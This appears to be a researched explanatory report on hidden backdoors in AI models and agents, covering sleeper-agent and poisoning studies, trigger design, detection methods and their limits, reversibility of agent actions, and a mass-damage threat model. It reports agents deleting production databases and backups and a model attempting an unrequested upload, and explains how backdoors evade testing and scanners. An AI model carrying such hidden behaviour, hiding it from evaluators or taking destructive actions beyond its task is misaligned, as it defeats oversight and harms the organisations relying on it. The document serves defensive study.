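# Which properties of a deployment make a hidden backdoor most damaging

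## What a hidden backdoor is and why the deployment decides the damage

A backdoor in an AI system is a hidden rule that produces harmful behaviour when a particular condition is present and ordinary behaviour otherwise. The condition, called the trigger, can be a phrase, a name, a date, an object in view of a camera, or a combination of facts that rarely occur together. Software engineers have long used "backdoor" for a concealed way into a computer. In machine learning, the word refers to something the system has learned to do, so a model can have a backdoor even if its files contain no malicious code.

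Suppose a small firm uses an AI assistant to compare the bank details on incoming invoices with those on file and flag any change, but a hidden rule makes the assistant approve every invoice from one supplier. The firm might process thousands of invoices before one from that supplier arrives with altered details, and until then the assistant would look accurate in every spot check. The same rule can do very different amounts of damage, depending on the deployment. If a bookkeeper rings suppliers before paying, the firm may lose nothing. If the assistant pays on its own, the money is gone within hours, and if it does so for ten thousand firms that buy from that supplier, the loss repeats across all of them.

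Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, writes the definition as a conditional policy, where a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action *a*:

- p(a | x, e, m, h) = p_mal(a | x, e, m, h) when T(x, e, m, h) = 1
- p(a | x, e, m, h) = p_benign(a | x, e, m, h) when T(x, e, m, h) = 0

Here *x* is what the user has typed, *e* is the surroundings (retrieved documents and tool descriptions), *m* is stored memory, and *h* is the harness, the software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools and credentials. *T* equals 1 when the trigger is present. Because *T* depends on all four, the trigger doesn't have to be in anything the user types. It can be in a retrieved email, in the set of permissions the system holds, or in facts that build up over a long conversation. Matsuoka concludes that testing a model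 in a chat window cannot certify it for use in a different harness.

### Where the rule can sit, and who could have put it there

The best-studied place for a backdoor is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. A rule learned there is present in every copy of the model. Organisations often attach an adapter, a small set of extra weights that fits a general model to one task, and an adapter can contain a rule that the base model lacks.

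The rule can also sit outside the model. An agent, which is a model connected to tools that let it take actions, commonly keeps a memory of earlier work or looks things up in a document store. A harmful instruction in either place reaches the model again whenever the agent retrieves it. The agent's configuration, made up of start-up instructions, plug-ins and tool descriptions, can have the same effect without any change to the model weights the developer released.

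The right repair depends on where the backdoor is. If it is in a poisoned memory, it will remain after an organisation swaps in a clean model, and wiping the memory won't remove a rule in the weights. Matsuoka therefore asks analysts to always state where a backdoor is, because the same loss of data can need quite different forensic work depending on the location.

Many people and organizations could have planted such a rule. The original developer has the broadest opportunity because it controls training, evaluation and the record of the model's provenance. A company that tunes the model further could also plant one, as could the maker of an adapter or plug-in, whoever configures the agent, an intruder in the service that distributes the files, or an outsider who gets text into the training data or the agent's memory. Matsuoka doesn't treat national origin or brand as evidence for or against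 a backdoor.

Several other problems cause similar damage but are not backdoors in this sense. In prompt injection, a clean model follows a malicious instruction that arrives in its input each time, rather than one planted in the model earlier. Ordinary malware can hide in the files that load a model. A company that hosts a model can keep what its customers type without using a hidden rule.

### Why researchers take the threat seriously

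In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues, in a project led by the AI company Anthropic, trained language models as "sleeper agents", which gave the subject its popular name. Miyazono's *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents* describes a model that hid security flaws in the code it wrote, but only when the prompt indicated a certain year. The team then applied standard safety training. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the behaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning (further training on examples of good answers), reinforcement learning from human feedback (training on people's ratings of answers) and adversarial training (provoking bad behaviour and training against it). In some instances, adversarial training made the models better at recognising their triggers and so at hiding the behaviour, which made them look safe under evaluation.

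Hubinger's team planted the backdoors themselves and did not design the experiment to measure how often backdoors get into models. They found that if one does get in, a developer cannot count on routine safety training to remove it.

An attacker might plant such a rule through the training data, since large models learn from text gathered across the public web. Researchers had generally assumed that the attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of that text, which for a big model would mean an impractical amount. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest models saw more than twenty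 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. One hundred documents were not enough. In further experiments on fine-tuning, the later and smaller stage of training, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, and the models still behaved normally when the trigger was absent.

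The finding has limits. In the main experiments, the backdoor only made the model produce gibberish, which is easy to measure and does little harm. Anthropic, a partner in the study, wrote that it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as writing flawed code. Souly and colleagues also found that continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor, and they did not test whether one planted this early would survive the safety training a commercial model goes through. The result undermines the old reassurance about scale, but it does not demonstrate a complete attack on a finished product.

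In 2026, research moved from models that write text to agents that act. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a laboratory result in which a very small change to a model's stored weights, with no retraining, produced an agent that behaved normally in standard safety evaluations. When the trigger appeared, the agent carried out an attacker's command with whatever permissions it already held. The permissions that the organisation running the agent had already granted therefore set the upper limit on the damage. An attacker would need write access to the weights, and Microsoft had not seen anyone use the technique in practice. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that advanced AI agents can identify such changes when told to look for them. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues,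 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and model files can lead coding agents to run malicious code.

### Conditional misbehaviour that nobody planted

All of these studies involve a deliberate attacker, but conditional misbehaviour can also appear without one. Microsoft acknowledged in February 2026 that "benign failures" in building a model could produce backdoor-like behaviour. The most detailed evidence comes from *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). It builds on the earlier discovery of emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, may begin to behave badly on unrelated subjects. One proposed remedy is to dilute the bad examples with good ones. *Conditional misalignment* examines whether dilution removes the problem or hides it.

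They built a set of recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and all other dishes were harmless, then trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures with 10%, 20% or 30% poisonous recipes. They asked the models general questions in two versions, one neutral and one with a fishing or maritime theme, and sampled 100 answers to each. The models gave no misaligned answers to the neutral versions at any mixture, but gave some to the themed versions. The table shows results on three of the questions for GPT-4o trained on the 20% mixture.

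| Subject of the question | Neutral version | Sea-themed version |
|---|---|---|
| Making money quickly | 0% | 4.3% |
| Choosing historical guests for a dinner party | 0% | 1.4% |
| Being bored on a trip | 0% | 8.7% |

None of these questions is a request for a recipe. The models had learned to associate a broader kind of bad behaviour with the sea. The GPT-4o model scored as well as the original on a standard test of truthfulness that didn't mention fish.

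The effect was larger in a second experiment, which mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversation. On standard questions, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. When the instructions asked for answers formatted like code, the rates rose to 22.3% and 31.2%, even though insecure code made up only 20% of the mixture. After follow-up training on as many as 10,000 examples of good conduct, a model could pass the standard questions and still misbehave when code-like cues appeared.

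Dubiński and colleagues rightly call their setup small-scale and artificial, since bad examples in real training data are not confined to seafood. They chose the bad examples deliberately but did not train the models to misbehave in general conversation whenever the sea came up. A developer who cleans up a flawed dataset by adding good material could unknowingly produce the same result. A trigger also need not work every time. In the recipe experiment, the firing rate, the probability that the system misbehaves when the trigger is present, was under 10% for each question in the table, so someone who happened on the right subject and tried it once would most likely have seen nothing wrong.

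Whether someone planted the rule makes little difference to the person it harms. But an accidental rule has no owner who knows the trigger and can choose when to use it, and that affects how much harm the rule is likely to do.

### What has happened outside the laboratory

Laboratory demonstrations of hidden backdoors are now plentiful, but Matsuoka found no public record of a complete large-scale attack, in which a dormant implant spreads widely, a trigger activates it and mass damage follows. He reviewed the public evidence up to 5 August 2026 and sorted it by strength, separating controlled experiments, observations of real systems and confirmed compromises. The ingredients of such an attack had all appeared separately in some form. Experiments had demonstrated hidden rules, and actual incidents had involved poisoned software packages and agents that crossed their permitted boundaries.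 He also warns against multiplying success rates from unrelated experiments to estimate how likely the full sequence is.

The closest incident since then to a suspected backdoor in a released model involved Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. On 26 October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere, a competitor, reported that the model had tried to upload a file to a storage server in Beijing during a security test. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere* (2026) recounts that the task was to write a rule for detecting malware downloads, and that the model had just written in its reasoning that it would use no tools. The file held only a placeholder string. Cohere's sandbox, a sealed test environment, had no internet access and blocked the request.

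Cohere could not tell whether the behaviour was a deliberate backdoor or left over from training, and outside researchers thought a training quirk more likely. The behaviour occurred in fewer than one call in 100,000, and a clean re-run of the same prompt produced a normal answer. That counts against a simple trigger in the prompt, although a backdoor that rarely fires would look much the same. The security company Check Point replayed the moment 64 times (*Backdoor or Confused Agent?*, 2026). Wes (2026), in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*, notes that the destinations varied, which would be unexpected if an implant were built to deliver data to a single owner. On this evidence, a confused agent is a better explanation than a backdoor.

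The episode still shows how the deployment affects the damage. In a post that Bot Mutiny quotes, Cohere warned that if the model had been running on a developer's ordinary, connected laptop, the upload would have gone through and people would have found out only afterwards. A missing network route kept the model's single attempt from causing a leak, whether or not anyone planted the behaviour.

Other recent cases involve AI tools but no learned rule. Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft's GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials* describes self-spreading malware aimed at AI coding tools. Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) describes a fake add-on that opened a lasting remote connection to the victim's machine, which is a "backdoor" in the older sense. Both cases show that attackers are interested in the supply chain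 around AI systems, but neither is evidence that anyone has hidden a conditional rule in a model and used it.

It is hard to judge how much comfort to take from the lack of known cases. Banerjee, writing about attacks on the integrity of AI systems, points out that the most successful sabotage never becomes public, since victims dislike admitting to it and attackers have no reason to publicize it. A backdoor that works as intended also looks like an ordinary error when it fires. The public record would therefore look the same whether such attacks were very rare or a few had succeeded.

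### Whether a backdoor exists, and what it would do

The expected harm from a backdoor is the probability that the system contains one, multiplied by the average harm a backdoor would do if present. The two factors depend on different things. The probability depends on who trained and modified the system, what data went into it and how well each supplier protected the files. Nobody can yet defensibly estimate this probability for a given product, and the organisation using the system often has little control over it.

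The harm depends largely on the deployment, much of which can be inspected today. Matsuoka describes two extremes. A model that runs on local machines with no network connection cannot send data out on its own, even if its weights contain a rule to do so. A model with no backdoor that is only modestly easy to mislead can do substantial harm if its harness grants it too much authority. An assessor can therefore set aside how likely a backdoor is, assume there is one, and ask what it could do in this particular office, court, ward or home before somebody stopped it.

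## Whether anyone can see the trigger, and who can produce it

How long a backdoor can do harm depends in part on whether anyone notices its trigger. "Trigger observability" means how easily a given person can notice that the trigger is present and that the system's behaviour changed with it. The term is sometimes used loosely to also cover who can produce the trigger and how often it appears by itself, but these are separate matters. If the trigger is a surname on a job application, everyone who opens the file sees the name, but nobody has a reason to think it affects the ranking. An outsider can produce the trigger by sending in an application under that name, and it also appears by itself whenever somebody with that name applies.

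People can miss a trigger because they cannot see it or because they do not connect it with the change in behaviour. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports an example of each. Characters that do not show on a screen set off the hidden behaviour in 86.4% of triggered tests. The topic of artificial intelligence, which any reader would see but few would suspect, set it off in 99.2%.

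What people can notice also depends on their role in the deployment. An applicant, patient or litigant usually sees only the outcome of their own case and has nothing to compare it with. The deployer could compare many cases if someone records the feature that triggers the backdoor. The provider has the model but may never see the cases. A user may not see the trigger if it is in a retrieved document or, as in the experiments of *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026), in the model's own earlier answer.

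| Trigger | Who can notice it | Who can make it appear | How often it appears by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare phrase | Anyone who reads the input closely, since it looks out of place | Anyone who can get text to the system | Almost never |
| Ordinary name | Everyone sees it, hardly anyone suspects it | Anyone who can submit a document, including people who simply have that name | As often as the name occurs |
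| Date | Everyone knows the date, but somebody has to connect it with the change | Nobody needs to, though whoever sets the system's clock can | Never before the date, then in every case |
| Combination of facts | Hardly anyone, since each fact is ordinary | Someone who knows the combination and can supply all of it | Rarely, even if each fact is common |

If the trigger is a date that switches the behaviour on permanently, it affects every later case. That makes the harm large, but it also gives the deployer a better chance of noticing, because results change in all cases on the same day. A trigger that requires a combination of facts causes no such sudden change. If three unrelated facts each occur in one case in 50, all three occur together in one case in 125,000, so a reviewer could see each fact every day and never see all three together. For example, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026),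 in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, built a model that slanted its political answers only when a user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position.

A mention of a person can also be a hard trigger to notice. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained roughly 800 backdoored models with several kinds of trigger. One group wrote negatively about Elon Musk whenever he came up and behaved normally otherwise. The researchers consider this the stealthiest attack in their collection, because the prompt contains no odd word to find and a defender would already have to suspect that Musk was the trigger.

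Backdoors also tend to respond to more inputs than the people who plant them intend. In the smallest model tested in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a single fragment of the trigger set off the behaviour about half the time. Hughes and colleagues trained a model to respond to phrases referring to Joe Biden, and the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama then set it off in up to 97% of tests. The trading firm Jane Street ran a public contest to find hidden triggers, in which the warm-up trigger was the first 15 digits of pi. According to *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, merely mentioning pi often set it off. This makes testers more likely to find a backdoor by accident, but it also exposes people whom nobody meant to target.

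### Who can make the trigger appear

Many organisations invite strangers to send them input that could contain a trigger. Employers ask for CVs, courts accept filings and insurers take claims. An attacker who knows the trigger can include it in a submission without breaking into anything, and can choose the day, the case and the number of attempts.

An attacker who can try many times doesn't need a backdoor that fires every time. If it fires on one attempt in ten, 20 attempts give an 88% chance that it fires at least once. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues observe in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, that an unreliable backdoor may be enough for an attacker when the trigger reaches the model many times or the model has many users. The deployer has some control over the number of attempts. An employer that accepts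 one application per person gives an attacker fewer tries than a chat service that accepts unlimited messages.

A trigger that works only through an on-site camera or microphone is harder for an attacker to use. Somebody has to bring the right object into the ward or speak the right phrase in the room, one site at a time, where other people may remember them. This limits the possible attackers mostly to staff, residents, visitors and contractors. They are a far smaller group than everyone with an email address, but the hospital or care home already trusts them.

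A trigger that occurs naturally can activate a backdoor without an attacker at run time. Reese and colleagues describe image backdoors that respond to an ordinary feature, such as a red car or a person wearing glasses, so nobody has to alter the picture. Access controls and filters for suspicious submissions have no intruder or altered input to catch, and whoever planted the backdoor may have lost all contact with the system years earlier. The person who sets off the trigger may also be the victim. For example, one model that Haselhorst and colleagues built adopted an inappropriate romantic tone when a user disclosed acute emotional distress.

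Accidental backdoors start out with naturally occurring triggers, but an attacker could later use them deliberately. The TrojAI teams found that clean models often learn false shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. Reese and colleagues warn that an attacker who discovers such a shortcut could exploit it like a planted trigger.

An attacker who waits for the trigger to occur naturally faces a trade-off. A common trigger does more harm but is more likely to turn up in testing, while a rare one escapes testing but seldom activates the backdoor. A trigger that outsiders can submit removes this trade-off, because it can be absent from every test and then appear whenever the attacker wants. A date chosen by the attacker can work the same way. An open submission channel is therefore more worrying for a deployer than the trigger's natural frequency would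 suggest.

### What a test on ordinary cases can find

Suppose a tester draws *n* cases at random from the same stream of work that the system will handle. A case contains a triggered failure only if the trigger is present, which has probability *q* (the trigger rate), and the backdoor then fires, which has probability *s* (the firing rate). A single case is free of triggered failures with probability 1 − *qs*. If the cases are independent, the probability that the whole test contains none is:

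(1 − *qs*)^*n*

If a trigger appears in one case in 100,000 and fires 90% of the time it appears, a test of 10,000 cases has only about a 9% chance of containing a triggered failure. To raise that chance to 95%, the tester needs about 333,000 cases. The table gives the same calculation for other trigger rates, with the firing rate still at 90%.

| Trigger rate in the test cases | Chance that 10,000 cases contain a triggered failure | Cases needed for a 95% chance |
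|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% | about 3,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 59% | about 33,300 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9% | about 333,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.9% | about 3.3 million |
| Trigger absent | 0% | no number is enough |

Even these figures overstate how well the test works, because somebody still has to recognise the failure. If the trigger appears in one case in 100,000, the backdoor adds at most 0.0009 percentage points to the average-case error, the error rate over a representative sample. If the system also makes ordinary mistakes in 2% of cases, a test of 333,000 cases will contain about 6,660 of those and about three triggered failures, with nothing to distinguish the three. In a deployment that handles a million cases a year, the trigger would appear about ten times and cause about nine failures.

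The last row of the table may be the most realistic. If the trigger is a future date or a phrase that the attacker has not yet sent, it won't appear in a set of past cases. The trigger rate in such a test is zero, so the formula gives a 100% chance of missing the backdoor, whatever the sample size.

Choosing the right test cases helps far more than adding cases. A tester who guesses the trigger and includes it every time needs only two cases for a 99% chance of exposing a backdoor that fires 90% of the time. If the backdoor fires only 5% of the time, close to the 4.3% that Dubiński and colleagues measured on one of their sea-themed questions, the tester needs 59 such cases for a 95% chance. Guessing the trigger is the hard part. If a file records 100 yes-or-no facts about a person and the trigger is a combination of three, there are 161,700 ways to pick them, and a tester would have to try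 each one many times to find a backdoor that seldom fires.

### Searching a model for an unknown trigger

The alternative is to examine the model itself. The US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity started TrojAI in 2020 to test whether this could work. Research teams wrote detectors, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology helped run them on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models, from image classifiers to language models.

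The teams settled on two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the tester has similar clean models for comparison, but Reese and colleagues report that the traces of a backdoor become statistically insignificant in large, complex models. Trigger inversion works backwards from misbehaviour to an input that causes it. It takes much more computing, but Reese and colleagues judge it arguably the more successful method in the programme's contests, especially as the models grew.

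Neither method became a dependable general test. Detectors were often too specific to the models in one round of the contest and needed considerable rework for another kind of AI. Natural shortcuts in clean models caused false alarms. Some detectors also depended on the backdoor firing reliably. In a contest round on language models, four teams' best detectors separated clean from backdoored models perfectly. When evaluators tested these detectors on models whose triggers worked less consistently, the worst did roughly no better than guessing. In an earlier round on question-answering models, performance dropped only slightly, so the weakness is not universal.

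Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security challenge, because there are so many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. The programme also did little work on models with more than seven billion parameters, a small size by current standards.

In February 2026, Microsoft released research on a scanner that looks for backdoors in language models. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. When given the formatting marks that normally come just before a user's message, such a model often repeats fragments of those examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects text from the model under 510 settings and picks out recurring strings. It ranks them by how closely the model's behaviour matches three further signs of a trigger: the model attends to the trigger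 almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes less varied, and its output departs from what it would normally write. The scanner then tests whether any of the ten highest-ranked strings changes the model's behaviour. It doesn't need to recover the trigger's exact wording, because an approximate version often activates the backdoor too.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tried the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It caught 36 of the 41 that had learned to repeat a fixed sentence. It also found working triggers in five of the six that had learned to write insecure code, though one of those triggers looked nothing like the original. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of passing that test. The result is therefore weak evidence of how many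 false alarms to expect across a public library of many thousands of models.

The scanner needs the model's files, so customers who can reach a model only through a provider's online interface cannot use it. Microsoft says that it works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, that it may miss other types of backdoor, and that nobody has yet tried it on models that also handle images. Because the experiments mostly concerned fixed phrases, the scanner best suits two of the triggers compared earlier, the rare phrase and a date written into the prompt in set words. There is little reason to expect it to find a combination of facts. The scanner also relies on memorised examples, which is a weakness because Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of memorisation when they tried it on a backdoor of their own.

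Hughes and colleagues set a different task, in which the defender has the weights and knows which kind of harm to look for, but has no training data or clean copy of the model. In a post accompanying the paper, Hughes, Xing and colleagues compare three ways of recovering the trigger. Two adjust an input step by step until it provokes the harmful behaviour. Neither ever recovered the planted trigger, and both instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that break down a model's refusals in general. The third method measures how sharply each candidate trigger disturbs the model's reliance on the weights that carry out refusal. It recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time.

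That figure needs some care, because the successful method ranks a list of candidates and can only find a trigger that is on it. A simpler test in the paper has the same limit. It ranked about 24,000 random word fragments, plus the planted trigger, by how often each produced the harm. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 settings, but a real defender would not know to add it to the list. On one model, 97% of the random fragments also produced the harm, so first place there meant nothing.

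The researchers did find that many of their backdoored models were odd in other ways. Some were unusually easy to jailbreak, and scores on a standard truthfulness test moved by as much as 10 percentage points. Such oddities are a useful reason to reject a model, but a normal score is only weak evidence that a model is safe, since Dubiński's fish-recipe model did as well on a truthfulness test as the original model.

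Published recovery rates may also be too high, because researchers usually test detectors on backdoors they have planted in a standard way. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) varied how they trained backdoors into small text classifiers, which made the backdoors harder to detect in 12 of 18 comparisons. In one case, a detector's accuracy on backdoored models fell from 100% to zero.

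Jane Street's contest came closer to an independent trial, since the searchers had not planted the backdoors. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes three large models of 671 billion parameters each. Entrants had the full weights and a way to inspect the models' internal activity. About 15 people found the backdoor in a small warm-up model. Three worked out the full trigger and behaviour of the first large model, and nobody fully identified those of the other two. Another entrant reports in *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1* that prompting failed but methods using the models' internals partially succeeded. The entrants were volunteers, so a well-funded laboratory might do better. But they knew that each model had a backdoor, and an ordinary buyer would not know this.

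### Whether a search must know what harm it is looking for

Researchers disagree about whether anyone can search for a backdoor without knowing what it does. Hughes and colleagues argue that defence is impossible unless the defender knows the attack objective. They point out that a language model already contains a nearly endless number of harmless conditional rules. For example, if a user writes "Respond Spanish:" before a question, the model answers in Spanish, through a mechanism much like a backdoor's. A search for all conditional behaviour would therefore produce an overwhelming number of false alarms. They add that a good backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears, so a searcher has to know what to look for.

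*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for the first part of this argument. It studied models with a planted trigger that switched the language of the answer. The parts of the model that responded to the trigger overlapped substantially with those that handle the choice of language in normal use. Because the backdoor reused existing parts of the model, it is harder to distinguish from ordinary behaviour by its location.

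Bullwinkel and colleagues detected most of their backdoored models without assuming any knowledge of the trigger or the harm. Haselhorst and colleagues, who also assume no such knowledge, train a trusted public model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden rule, so prompts on which the two models still differ point towards the trigger. For a backdoor triggered by declarations of obsession with Harry Potter, the prompts that stood out included ordinary talk about Harry Potter and declarations of obsession with other fictional series. An auditor could have worked out the trigger from these related prompts without ever trying the trigger itself.

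The method gave a signal even for the trigger that combined federal employment with a policy question, though a weaker one than for most of the other backdoors. It does poorly when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because nothing is close to such a string in meaning. The researchers tested it only on models of about seven to nine billion parameters and placed a few test prompts close to the triggers. They warn that a clean result does not prove there is no backdoor.

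These results count against the claim that defence is impossible without a known objective, at least for fairly simple backdoors. A search can begin without a definition of the harm, but somebody still has to supply one before calling the result a backdoor. Microsoft's scanner finds candidate triggers without knowing the harm, but its last step needs a way to measure whether behaviour has become worse, and Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for fixed sentences and another for insecure code. Haselhorst's method leaves that judgement to a human auditor. In a hiring system, somebody would have to decide in advance which changes in ranking count as harmful.

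An attacker who knows the search method is a more serious obstacle. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) read part of the trigger from the weights of small models, without running them, for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. When he attacked his own method, he found ways to defeat it completely, one of which left the backdoor working perfectly. He also reviews proofs that some backdoors are undetectable even to an auditor who has all the weights. These proofs rule out a scanner that works on every model, but they cover only particular kinds of network and assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly, so they do not show that a backdoor planted through poisoned training data must escape detection.

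Many deployers cannot use Microsoft's scanner, Haselhorst's comparison or Khilar's reading of the weights, because all three require the model's files. A law firm or clinic that rents a model online does not have those files. It can still test the system on its own cases, though the arithmetic above limits what such tests can find. It can also ask which scans the provider has run and what kinds of trigger those scans could have found.

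## What the system can do, and whether it can be undone

A deployer who cannot rule out a backdoor can still limit what it could do. A harmful output does damage only through the authority the deployment gives it, meaning the actions that follow without anyone else's agreement. The acted-on rate, *a*, is the probability that a harmful output becomes a real action or decision.

When a system drafts text for someone who may ignore it, only a small share of its outputs are acted on. The share is much higher for recommendations that people usually follow, even if a person formally makes the decision, and it is close to 100% for an agent that pays invoices or deletes files by itself. An agent whose permissions also cover the backups or logs is even more dangerous, because it can destroy the copies needed for recovery, or the evidence of what happened, along with the original files.

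An accident in April 2026 came close to this worst case. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a coding agent misread a routine task and deleted the live database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, together with all its backups. The outage lasted 30 hours. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, which hosted the database. The agent had found an access token on the user's machine that was valid for the customer's entire account, and the deletion carried over to the backups, which then looked unavailable. Railway's documentation already listed a similar limitation, that wiping a storage volume deletes all its backups. Railway also keeps disaster copies at another site. Abdelwahab writes that the customer got all its data back, but the OECD entry lists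 significant data loss. The agent had no known backdoor, but a backdoored agent with the same token could have deleted the same data on purpose.

### Four grades of reversibility

| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Undone at no cost | Someone can restore the earlier state exactly and at once | An unwanted edit to a draft, when the software saved the previous version |
| Undone at a cost | Someone can restore the earlier state, but only with time, money or lost work | A deleted database that staff rebuild from a separate copy |
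| Only compensated | The effect remains, and a further action partly makes up for it | A false notice to customers, followed by a correction |
| Permanent | Nothing restores the earlier state or makes up for the loss | A private file that outsiders have read |

Undoing an action can take a great deal of work. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that reportedly wiped a finished season from a production server. If the raw footage survives, editors can cut the season again, but they would have to repeat months of work. Whether an action counts as reversible can also depend on who bears the loss. *Revisable by Design* (2026) classes an action as irreversible if compensation is possible but prohibitively expensive, so a loss that a bank could absorb might be permanent for a small firm.

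Free and exact restoration is harder than an "undo" button suggests. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for it. Somebody must have recorded the full earlier state, whoever restores it must already be authorized to write it back, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed state. An audit log may meet only the first requirement. For the same reason, *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends describing undo by its consequences. For example, reverting a file on one computer does not retract a release that customers have already downloaded.

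Estimates of how often agents do irreversible things vary widely. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the losses were unrecoverable, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to repair. People are more likely to report painful losses, so these shares probably overstate the danger of a typical mistake. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used a model to classify 998,481 actions by agents running on Anthropic's models, and only 0.8% were classed as irreversible.

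Neither figure predicts what a backdoor would do, because almost all the actions Anthropic counted were ordinary work. Someone who plants a backdoor can choose the most damaging action available, so a deployer learns more from the worst action the system's permissions allow than from the average one.

### How an action becomes permanent

The reversal window is how long someone can still undo a harmful action without excessive loss or effort. It depends on how the action is carried out as well as on the action itself. At the time the PocketOS agent deleted the database, customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. The agent used an older programming interface, where the same deletion took effect immediately.

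An action that is reversible at first can also become permanent if it goes unnoticed. Suppose a company keeps nightly backups for 90 days, and a backdoored assistant changes the payment terms in some customer records. If staff notice on day 1, they can restore the previous night's copy and lose a few hours of work. On day 30 a clean copy still exists, but restoring all of it would erase a month of legitimate changes, so somebody has to find the altered entries one by one. By day 100 every remaining backup contains the wrong terms, and the company can recover the correct ones only if it has the original contracts elsewhere.

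Waghmare and Sufi showed in small, controlled tests that undoing an agent's actions can also erase work done since. When someone had edited a file after the agent, restoring the old version erased the later edit in all eight cases. Merging the versions preserved later edits to a separate paragraph, but a person had to decide what to keep when both edits affected the same line. In a database test, removing a table that the agent had created also erased a row that someone had since added. The database then matched its state before the agent acted, so a check against that state would have passed despite the loss.

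### Undoing the harm and repairing the system

Removing a backdoor prevents further harm, but it doesn't recover money or retract a message. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, distinguishes between correcting a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an effect on the outside world. The last capability is the rarest. In the vast majority of the systems surveyed, an operator who discovered a poisoned record would have no definite list of the decisions it had influenced. A company could therefore replace its model quickly and still not know which past payments to check.

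Restoring a backup quickly may recover lost files but also bring back a poisoned memory. Matsuoka recommends first revoking the agents' credentials, blocking outside connections and making shared storage read-only. These steps work even before anyone has found the backdoor. Staff should then rebuild the memory and configuration from protected sources with a known history, and return permissions gradually after testing.

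### What must go wrong for mass damage

Matsuoka's August 2026 analysis asks what would have to be true for one hidden rule to cause destruction across many organisations. He calls the scenario "Order 66", after the command in *Star Wars* that turns an army against its own commanders. Many agents carry the same dormant instruction to delete everything they can reach, including backups. Six conditions must all hold:

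- **I:** the hidden rule is present.
- **D:** it survives until somebody or something activates it.
- **T:** the trigger activates it.
- **A:** the deployment lets the agent carry out the harmful action.
- **W:** an important target is within reach of that action.
- **U:** detection, containment and recovery fail to keep the damage within bounds.

The rule and its trigger must also reach enough agents. If *C* stands for all six conditions together and ∧ means "and", there are three routes:

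- Planted before release: *C* ∧ R_I ∧ R_T
- Planted after release: *C* ∧ R_S ∧ R_T
- Passed between agents: *C* ∧ R_P

R_I means that a widely used model or add-on distributes the rule, and R_S means that shared memory or configuration distributes it later. R_T means that the trigger reaches many agents, and R_P means that agents pass the rule or its trigger to each other.

Every route requires all six conditions in *C*, so reliably preventing any one of them blocks every route. Blocking the ways of reaching agents takes more work, because a defender must stop either both R_T and R_P or all three of R_I, R_S and R_P. Scanning models before release addresses only R_I, leaving R_S and R_P open.

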